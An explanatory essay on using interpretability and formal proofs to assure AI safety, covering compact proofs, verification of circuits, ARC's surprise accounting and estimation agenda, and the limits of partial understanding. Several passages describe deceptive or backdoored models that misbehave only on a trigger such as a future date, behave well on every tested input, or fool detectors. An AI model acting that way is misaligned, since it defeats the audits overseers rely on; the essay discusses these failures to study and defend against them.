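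A developer can make an audit more relevant by having people outside the auditing team plant flaws in copies of the model it wants to release. They should use several training methods and leave some copies untouched. If the auditors find nearly all the planted flaws and raise few false alarms, the assessor has some reason to trust them on that model. But finding a planted flaw doesn't require knowing why the original model behaves as it does, so the developer should then also have the auditors predict, in writing, how the original will respond to requests they haven't studied.

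## Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Predictions and audits test an explanation only on the inputs somebody chose to run, but a mathematical proof can cover other inputs too. The proof's length may also indicate how good the explanation is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who understand why a model is accurate should be able to prove a bound on its accuracy in fewer steps than it takes to try every input.

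### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head, and they differed only in the random numbers used in training. On average they were right 99.92% of the time.

With *v* possible symbols and *k* positions, there are *vᵏ* inputs. Here that is 64⁴, or 16,777,216, few enough for a computer to try them all. This is a proof by brute force, and it gives the exact accuracy without anyone knowing how the network works. But it soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. With twenty numbers there are 64²⁰ inputs, and Gross and colleagues estimated that trying them all would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

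To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out the mechanism. The attention head gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold whenever the number goes up by one, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 39 and vastly more than 12. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights, so the largest dominates. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and lists containing only such numbers are very rare.

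### Proofs that use the mechanism

One shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network outputs 40 when the other numbers are 39 and two 12s, and also when they are 39 and two 7s, it must output 40 when they are 39, 12 and 7. The proof therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each. It is called the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with *v*³ instead of *v*⁴.

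Sub-cubic proofs are shorter still. They lump together all the numbers well below the largest, and if the network might fail on any of them, they count it as failing on all of them. Some also replace the table of attention weights with a simpler approximation. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
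|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and a cheaper check of its errors | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof needs about one four-millionth of the computation of brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The basic sub-cubic proof reduces computation by only a further factor of 16, and the guaranteed accuracy falls by another 25 points. For networks trained on lists of twenty numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

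The cubic proof guaranteed correct answers on 95.31% of the 16.8 million lists, which left about 787,000 unproven. An average network failed on about 13,000 lists, so it got most of the unproven ones right.

The last column gives the *unexplained dimensionality*, which is how many numbers someone would still have to read off the network after accepting the explanation's general claims. Brute force treats the network as a black box that produces 64 scores for each input, so the count is 16,777,216 × 64, or 2³⁰. The cubic proof splits the calculation into five tables, three with 64 × 64 entries and two with 4 × 64, for a total of 12,800 entries, or about 2¹⁴. Describing a pattern in a table reduces the count further. If all 64 rows of a 64 × 64 table are the same, for example, 64 entries can replace 4,096.

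The count has to be judged together with the length of the proof and the bound. If somebody claimed that every table is blank, there would be nothing left to fill in, but a valid proof based on that claim would guarantee almost nothing. Among proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds for networks whose attention was closer to the simplified pattern. This supports their idea, although even in the clearest case the closeness accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the bounds. They also admit that they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs.

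### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and one part of a network outputs *x* while another outputs −*x*. Their sum is always 0. A short proof that uses only the range of each output has to allow for any sum from −2 to 2, because it leaves out the fact that the two outputs always cancel.

A proof can sometimes recover such a connection with little extra computation. Gross and colleagues moved the predictable portion of one part into the other before looking for the worst case of each. In this example, doing so would give exactly 0. In the sub-cubic proof, the same step raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

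Small errors without any known pattern are harder to deal with. The main pattern in the attention table was about 620 times stronger than the next, so a simple approximation fitted the table very well. But the table is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing. Random errors usually cancel partly. A hundred random errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in either direction, but a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can rule out that all the errors have the same sign.

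Depth makes this worse, because later layers can magnify earlier errors. *BlockCert* (2025), a method for replacing the blocks of a language model with simpler versions, uses a theorem that bounds the total error by

*Σᵢ εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ over all later blocks j)*,

where *εᵢ* is the largest error in block *i* and *Lⱼ* is the most that block *j* can magnify a difference. If each of ten later blocks could double an error, the proof would have to multiply it by 1,024, even if the blocks usually shrink errors in practice.

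The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work by Gross and colleagues and was excited by the result. But in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof must account for every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour. In ARC's example, a neuron in an image model detects curves and passes this information to a later neuron. A proof of how the later neuron responds would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume there is no such neuron unless they find one.

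Proving that a pattern is absent can also be very hard. The digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often. ARC therefore works on heuristic explanations, which assume by default that there is no further structure.

ARC's argument is strongest for networks that developers trained without considering verification. Developers might be able to train networks that are easier to verify, but they would have to do so without losing too much capability.

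### Proofs as a test of rival explanations

Proofs can also help to choose between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation and turned it into a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

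The researchers couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. This is better evidence than a preference for the simpler or more familiar explanation. However, they wrote all the proofs, including those for their rivals' explanations, and someone else might have found better ones. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the proof may be too crude.

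Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the idea to networks that add numbers modulo 59 by the "pizza" algorithm. Earlier researchers had checked what a layer of 512 neurons did by trying every input, and Yip and colleagues explained how the layer does it. Each neuron in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of the rectangles approximates the whole area. The approximation was off by 3 to 5%, but the proof could guarantee only that the error was below a limit of 48 to 70%, depending on the part of the calculation. Yip and colleagues say the gap exists because they don't fully understand how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

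They also found that the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the network's final scores and the pizza formula for only 86%, even though the main part of the layer followed the pizza algorithm. Weaker signals in the same neurons made up for the pizza algorithm's trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

### Guarantees for larger networks

Formal verification of neural networks is older than compact proofs and usually has a narrower aim. As Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the problem, a verifier receives a network *f*, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs. It then has to determine whether there is any input *x* for which

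*x meets the input condition, and f(x) is unsafe*.

The input condition usually describes a small region around one example, such as all images that differ only slightly from a particular photograph. The proofs about the largest of four numbers, by contrast, cover every possible list.

Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to find circuits in small image classifiers. They ran each circuit alongside the full network and required a proof that their outputs stayed close throughout the region. All of the circuits found with the verifier passed this test, while circuits found by ordinary sampling passed in 9.5 to 46.5% of cases, depending on the set of images. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but for one set of photographs, finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

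Work on language models has not got as far. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studied sparse autoencoders and similar networks that researchers read in place of the original model. In one example, the strongest features of a request about growing a pathogen concerned disease, but after a slight rewording they concerned workplace culture. An assessor relying on those features would have let the reworded request through.

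Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far these substitutes can depart from GPT-2 when someone replaces words with synonyms. Retraining one autoencoder for verification reduced the limit by about 90%. Even so, they could prove survival under these changes for only two or three of its twenty strongest features. Part of the problem may be GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word after 21% of the smallest rewordings. Each proof also covers only one layer, and Ladner and Althoff cannot yet combine them into a proof about the whole model.

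Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined whether an attention head can be guaranteed to keep attending most to the same word when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. They worked mainly with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and also tested the 355-million-parameter version. Wang and colleagues had classed two heads in the indirect-object circuit as detectors of repeated names. For the smallest changes tested, the guarantee held in all 60 sentences for one head but in only one sentence for the other. Inspecting ordinary sentences would not have revealed how large this difference was.

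There are two reasons to be careful with these guarantees. First, for results that span several layers, Zhang and colleagues estimated part of the error from samples, so those results are not strictly proofs. Second, they put typical changes at 3 to 7% of what it would take to turn one word into its nearest neighbour, which is too small for anyone to make by typing a different prompt.

*BlockCert* scaled to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by putting errors measured on test prompts into its theorem. The theorem is proved, but it relies on these measurements, and the paper disclaims a formal guarantee for all inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit would stay the same if researchers made a limited number of edits to the dataset they used to find it. A circuit with this guarantee can still be a poor explanation.

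### The property has to be written down first

Some researchers want to build AI systems around proofs from the start. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), propose that powerful systems should run only if they come with a proof that they meet requirements set by people. They hope AI will do most of the work of finding the proofs, since a simple program can check a proof that was very hard to find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a broader programme with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the model.

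The main objection is that somebody has to supply the first two parts. This is trivial for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, because the correct answer has an exact definition and the world consists of 16.8 million lists. Nobody has an exact definition of a dangerous request. A developer could instead prove that the model never produces text that a classifier labels dangerous, but the proof would be only as good as the classifier. Whether a text helps someone make a weapon also depends on what that person already knows and can buy. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry had already listed specifying the property and modelling the environment among the main challenges in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*.

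Even in pure mathematics, someone has to check that the formal statement means what people think it does. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify theorems about one-layer networks, but a human expert still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the claim in English.

Defenders of the programme reply that the guarantee is meant to hold only relative to the model of the world. The model can include uncertainty and err on the side of caution, and the specification can rule out particular harms without capturing everything people value. Engineers also rely on simplified models when they certify bridges and aircraft. Any argument that a system is safe makes assumptions about the world, but a formal argument has to state them, so critics can examine them.

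This is a good reply for a system with a narrow task, such as controlling the temperature in a chemical plant, where engineers can define the dangerous states and measure how accurate their model is. It is much less convincing for a chat assistant that answers questions from anyone about anything, because writing an adequate specification may be as hard as solving the original safety problem.

### What a proof offers someone who doesn't follow the explanation

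An official can rely on the 95.31% figure even if they find the account of the attention head baffling. Gross and colleagues' proofs consist of a calculation that produces a number from a network's weights and a general argument that, for any network of this type, the number is never higher than the true accuracy. The official can have one expert check the argument and another repeat the calculation, and neither has to feel that the mechanism makes sense.

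The explanation doesn't have to be true. Wu and colleagues required their verifier to return a valid minimum accuracy whatever explanation it received, so a false explanation may make the figure uselessly low but can't make it too high. A false explanation in ordinary prose could lead readers to overestimate the accuracy.

The official still has to trust that the weights in the proof are those of the deployed network, which outsiders can't confirm if the developer keeps them secret. Gross and colleagues also left for future work the small differences between exact arithmetic and the rounded arithmetic that computers use. Their guarantee is an average over all lists, each counted as equally likely. If the lists people submit come mostly from the unproven 4.69%, the network could do much worse than the headline figure, although one can use the case-by-case calculation to work out a new bound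 for a different mix of lists.

For certification alone, the only advantage of a short proof is that it takes less compute to check. Brute force, which checks every permitted input, gives a better guarantee than any of the shorter proofs, although it teaches nothing about the mechanism. An assessor who only needs the accuracy should ask for brute force if there is enough compute to run it.

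## Explanations that no human has to follow

An official can rely on a compact proof without following the explanation behind it, but somebody had to find that explanation first. ARC wants to make human understanding unnecessary at that stage too. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations, written in a formal language, that might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use such an explanation to estimate how the network behaves, for example how often it does something catastrophic. ARC wants the algorithm to understand the network fully, while most interpretability research aims to give humans a partial understanding.

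This plan could still work even if networks use concepts that people can't learn. But it relies on a different optimistic assumption, that a good enough explanation always exists, is not much larger than the network, and can be found with a reasonable amount of effort.

ARC wants such explanations mainly because tests miss rare failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A developer could run this model millions of times today without seeing the failure, which would become common once 2032 arrived.

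### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

A heuristic explanation gives a best guess based on whatever structure people or programs have pointed out so far. For the digits of π, ARC's best guess is that one in ten is a 0.

New information can overturn a heuristic explanation. Suppose a circuit has three inputs, each true half the time, and outputs TRUE when *x₁* and *x₂* are both true and *x₂* and *x₃* are both true. Each pair is true a quarter of the time, so treating the pairs as independent gives an estimate that the circuit outputs TRUE 1/16 of the time. But both pairs contain *x₂*, so the circuit outputs TRUE whenever all three inputs are true. Noticing this raises the estimate to 1/8. The first estimate was reasonable, and nothing in the calculation showed that it was wrong.

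Despite this risk, heuristic explanations can be much more accurate than proofs. ARC wrote one for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. ARC roughly followed the cubic proof but estimated the small errors instead of assuming the worst case. The resulting estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the guarantees were. But an estimate, unlike a guarantee, can be too high. ARC hopes to make its conclusions robust by searching thoroughly for structure, so an assessor would need to know how thorough the search was.

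### Surprise accounting

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation by how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation:

*total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left given the explanation*.

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so correctly calling one toss of a fair coin carries one bit. The first term counts the choices in the explanation that could have gone either way, which stops people from explaining everything with a long list of special cases.

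ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit sends the same inputs through two halves, each of which combines them in pairs using AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
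|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits.

The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so specifying that it is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75 and carries only 0.415 bits, so 256 of them carry 106.25 bits.

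The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. Checking the 15 pairs takes 15 bits. Because of this pattern, the two halves tend to have opposite outputs. Paired inputs to the first layer are always opposite, a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates were random, this correlation would halve at each of the three layers, to −0.125 at the final gate. When the two outputs differ, an OR gate outputs TRUE, so the probability of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. That leaves 91.17 bits of surprise.

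Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Checking these seven pairs takes seven more bits. Since "not (A and B)" is the same as "not A, or not B", the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One half must therefore output TRUE, so the OR gate that combines them always outputs TRUE and no surprise is left.

The pattern of NOT gates reduced total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit, yet the final explanation depends on it. ARC wants programs to find explanations by reducing total surprise step by step, but a program that kept only clear improvements could have discarded this pattern and never found the full explanation.

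ARC knows that nobody can do much better than 23 bits here, because it built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it. For other systems, ARC proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The same standard applies to a lookup table. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the list may be the best explanation of its answers. But if the network uses a general rule, an explanation based on that rule should have a lower total surprise than the list.

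### Matching random sampling

ARC has since adopted the more practical goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The output could come from a catastrophe detector, a program that returns 1 if a model's response is catastrophic and 0 if not. The average output is then the probability of a catastrophic response.

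Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three things are all true of a response, each of which happens for one input in a million. If the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

*10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸*.

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe by waiting for catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, or some 32,000 years at a million runs a second. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million runs, or three seconds at the same rate.

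The saving depends on the three events being independent. If one input in a billion contains a signal that triggers all three, the true probability is at least a billion times higher than the estimate, but each event on its own still looks one-in-a-million. ARC wants to establish independence by understanding the structure of the model, the detector and the inputs, and that understanding would have to include any such hidden signal.

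ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that estimates of this kind are always possible. Let *M* be a type of network, *θ* its weights, *c* a context, and *x* the rest of the input. The principle holds that for every *M* there is an estimator *G*, and for every *θ* an explanation *π* no larger than a fixed multiple of *θ*, such that *G* meets three conditions at every tolerance *ε*:

1. Time: *G* takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/*ε*² times.
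2. Error: averaged over random contexts, *E*<sub>c</sub>*[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E*<sub>x</sub>*[M*<sub>θ</sub>*(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E*<sub>c</sub>*[Var*<sub>x</sub>*(M*<sub>θ</sub>*(c, x))]*.
3. Method: *G* is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

With *ε* = 0.01, for example, *G* can take about as long as 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25 and the squared error must be at most 0.000025, or a typical error of half a percentage point. Averaging 10,000 random runs would be equally accurate.

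Without the context, anyone could satisfy the principle by writing the right answer into the explanation for *G* to copy. The principle instead requires *G* to give good estimates for random contexts, and the explanation is too short to list an answer for each one. A 300-bit context has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. But *G* only has to be accurate on average over contexts, so its estimates can be badly wrong for a few of them.

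The third condition rules out generalising from examples. Suppose the explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than 0, and *G* runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs establish the output on only those 100 inputs. A deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone tests, so ARC doesn't want to infer from those tests that it behaves well on the others. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation for this exists and that *G* should need it to return 1.

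Matching sampling would not be enough to detect rare catastrophes. If one input in a trillion causes a catastrophe, the variance is about 10⁻¹². With *ε* = 0.001, or a million runs, the error condition allows a typical error of 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times the probability itself. An estimator that always answered "zero" would meet it. ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks have no structure to exploit. If the output depends on 1,024 effectively random values, for instance, no method does much better than checking as many of them as possible. ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling even on such networks would do far better on trained ones, which have plenty of structure. That is a reasonable hope, but it doesn't follow from the principle.

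An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. In another version of the principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation during training and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If it takes as long as training, the total computation doubles. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

### Very small trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC offers them as test cases for attempts to understand networks completely. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

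The smallest network that ARC discusses has 10 parameters, reads two numbers, and makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC worked out its error rate with a handful of calculations, while random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The explanation had a total surprise of about 40 bits, most of it from checking that two pairs of quantities were equal to within one part in about 2,000. Training probably had to make these quantities nearly equal for the network to work, so ARC is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

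The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched sampling and thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure of this one. It also used what it had learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

ARC did not manage to understand a network with 432 parameters that finds the second largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, apart from the most recent, and others compare the latest number with the largest of a list that leaves one number out. Leaving a number out helps because the second largest becomes the maximum once the largest is removed. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that was right 99% of the time. Many interpretability researchers would regard this as a successful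 explanation. But the hand-built network had 22 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the original's neurons to them or turn its partial explanation into a good estimate of the original's accuracy.

ARC challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network and said that success would be a major breakthrough. Its later posts report no solution. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher gives his personal view that the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of identifying structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". A language model with a billion parameters is more than two million times as large as the network that ARC could not explain.

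### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues, is about estimating the average output of multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The weights are random, and the inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve.

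The method works forward through the network without running it on any input:

1. Start with the inputs, whose averages, spreads and correlations are known exactly.
2. Use the first layer's weights to estimate the same statistics for its activations, along with some statistics that describe how three or more activations vary together.
3. Do the same for each later layer.
4. Report the estimated average at the last layer.

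The statistics are called cumulants, and the method is called cumulant propagation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarises the results. For a network with *n* units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*², while cumulant propagation takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*² for a similar error. For any fixed number of layers, the method is therefore faster than sampling once the layers are wide enough.

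In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the new method beat sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, and some reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. They did even better on rare events. With *N* runs, sampling gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in *N*. With similar compute, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in *N* with an error below 30%. If *N* were a million, such an event would happen once in a hundred million inputs.

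These results are impressive, but they are measured in arithmetic operations. In practice the method often takes longer than sampling, because ARC hasn't optimised it for real hardware. It also gets worse as networks get deeper. The most important limitation is that a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no hidden aims to find. Training can create particular relationships among many activations that the current method would ignore. ARC compares the result to the first part of a proof by induction. It has handled networks before training, and now has to show how to update the estimate after each training step, which it expects to be much harder.

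### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a competition to improve on these methods. Contestants write a program that receives a random network's weights and estimates the average outputs of its last layer. AIcrowd scores the programs on accuracy and how much computation they use. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

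According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in the first main phase instead tended to be variations of sampling. One successful approach was to spread the inputs as evenly as possible, choosing them in advance without looking at the network. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports that this approach scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling.

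In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, another contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the entries with help from a language model. One team had developed a version of cumulant propagation with 77% less error than an earlier one. Its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread inputs on the same networks, and its official score was about 2.6 times worse than ordinary sampling's.

These networks had 32 layers, and ARC already knew that its methods worked less well on deeper networks. For the second phase, the organisers halved the number of layers and made each one four times wider, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. If a mechanistic method wins, it will therefore have won on networks chosen partly to suit it. Entries close on 17 October 2026.

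The first phase doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good estimator exists. But many people competing for prize money failed to find one for deep random networks, which should be far easier than trained ones. The contest also provides little evidence about rare failures, because it scores only average outputs. Evenly spread inputs can make an estimate of the average much more accurate and still miss a failure that happens once in a billion inputs.

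### Objections to the agenda

An early objection was that ARC had only moved the difficulty of making AI safe into the problem of finding explanations. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls finding them the likely main technical risk. It replies that a formal definition of an explanation would make finding one a well-defined search problem, whereas in much of AI safety people can't define what they want. This would be progress, but a well-defined problem can still be hopeless in practice, as factoring RSA-2048 has been so far. ARC also still lacks the definition. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", only a rule never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what one has seen.

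ARC also relies on the idea that any behaviour too strange to be a coincidence has a structural reason. Nobody has proved this, and some behaviour has no reason inside the network. A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because its training text did. Paris became the capital for reasons in French history, so an explanation of the network has to accept the association as a brute fact. But an explanation-finding program that accepts brute facts too readily could also accept "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to", which is what needs explaining. Critics doubt that anyone can correctly specify which facts the program should accept without explanation.

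ARC partly answers this by treating the world and the model differently. Training has shaped a model's weights to produce behaviour that looks good to people, and may have shaped them to fool people, but French history wasn't shaped to do either. ARC is therefore willing to learn from examples what users tend to ask, but not how the model will respond. The distinction is sensible, but the model stores the fact about Paris in the same weights as any tendency to deceive, and ARC's answer doesn't show how to tell them apart.

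A defender might add that an explanation built up during training should treat as basic only what the training process treats as basic. A critic can reply that a deceptive tendency may contribute nothing to the model's performance in training, in which case a program that explains that performance need not account for the tendency.

Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes watching the training and recording each structure as it appears. If watching the training is necessary, an outside assessor who receives only the finished weights may be unable to produce or check the explanation.

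### What people would still have to trust

If ARC succeeded, an algorithm would understand the network in the sense that it could use an explanation to make good estimates. The people who approve the network would not have to understand it, but they would need good reasons to trust the explanation, the estimator, the definition of a catastrophe and the choice of inputs.

Assessors could test the estimator on events common enough to count, or on rare flaws planted deliberately. The explanation is harder to check. ARC's estimator doesn't have to verify its explanation, so a false one could make a dangerous model look safe, which can't happen with a compact proof. ARC accepts this because it wants accuracy on average over the randomness of training, and because some true facts about a network have no short proof. A version that required verification would allow the estimator's running time to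 grow by a factor of the network's size. For a model with a billion parameters, that could mean running a billion times longer, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. Assessors would therefore have to trust the program that produced the explanation and the developer's account of the training, or rerun both the program and the training themselves.

Somebody also has to define a catastrophe. ARC suggests that the detector could be a group of AI models that investigate each response. A more intelligent model might fool them, and then even a perfect estimator would only show how often they raise an alarm. For example, a camera might show a smiling person because the person is there or because someone tampered with the camera. ARC hopes to tell these cases apart by checking whether a response looks good for the usual reason, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. But *A Mike's-Eye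 View* says that nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture and that the work is mostly on hold. It also says that the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. ARC's principle uses random strings of bits, while an assessor cares about the requests people will make. ARC proposes to learn the pattern of real requests from examples, but has spent little time on the details. It also wants a program to search for kinds of input that make a catastrophe more likely, including inputs that nobody can produce. In principle, this would answer Hubinger's objection about a model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048, because an estimator could account for such inputs without anyone finding the factors.

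Even an accurate estimate applies only to the inputs it assumes. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in a trillion per request, for requests like last year's. Then someone discovers a trick that makes the model cause a catastrophe 1% of the time, and people use it in one request out of every thousand. The chance per request is now one in 100,000, ten million times higher, although the model hasn't changed and the original estimate was correct.

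## From understanding part of a model to a claim about all of its behaviour

ARC wants estimates that account for a whole network, but most developers who cite their understanding of a model as a reason to deploy it have studied only part of it. They might show that a certain mechanism produces a model's refusals and conclude that the model won't help anyone make a weapon. A few good experiments can support the claim about the mechanism, but they don't test the broader conclusion, which requires that nothing in the network ever produces harmful help.

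### What the unexplained part could do

Suppose a model gives one score to refusing and another to complying, and does whichever scores higher. Let *d(x)* be the refusal score minus the compliance score on request *x*. An explanation accounts for part of this difference, *e(x)*, and leaves a remainder, *r(x)*:

*d(x) = e(x) + r(x)*.

Suppose also that *e(x)* is at least 6 on every dangerous request. The model then refuses them all, provided that the remainder stays above −6. The remainder might be about 1 or −1 on most requests, but if it is −8 on one request in a million, and *e(x)* is 6 there, the model complies with that request. The average squared remainder would rise only from 1 to 1.000063, which nobody would notice.

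A complete account of the model would justify a claim about all of its behaviour, because nothing would be left unexplained. A proof that the unexplained part can never outweigh the explained part on a dangerous request would also justify it. The proof would only have to limit the size of the unexplained part's effect, without describing what that part does, but the limit would have to hold for every permitted input. Compact proofs achieve this for tiny networks, and their guarantees weaken quickly as networks grow.

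Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, asked in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they hadn't missed a deceptive circuit. A commenter replied that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run their explanation in place of the model, which would remove anything hidden in the other 0.1%.

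One problem with this answer is that an explanation can carry over more information from the original model than the people who wrote it realise. Another commenter noted that a sparse autoencoder passes on the exact strength of each feature, and those numbers may contain information that the features' labels leave out. Parts that make sense individually may do something unexpected in combination. The replacement could also be much less capable than the original. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

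Removing a known mechanism is easier, but it leaves the rest of the network in place. Barez and colleagues give the example of a report that concludes a deceptive circuit is completely gone, even though a backup pathway has emerged since the removal.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

Nobody has a good measure of how much of a large model people understand. Researchers have published several percentages, but each is a percentage of something different.

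Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If that estimate is right, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts. Even a feature that researchers have found may have the wrong label. Amodei also expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had traced a small number by hand.

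In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers by replacing part of the network with a more readable substitute. They got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those, they thought they had captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

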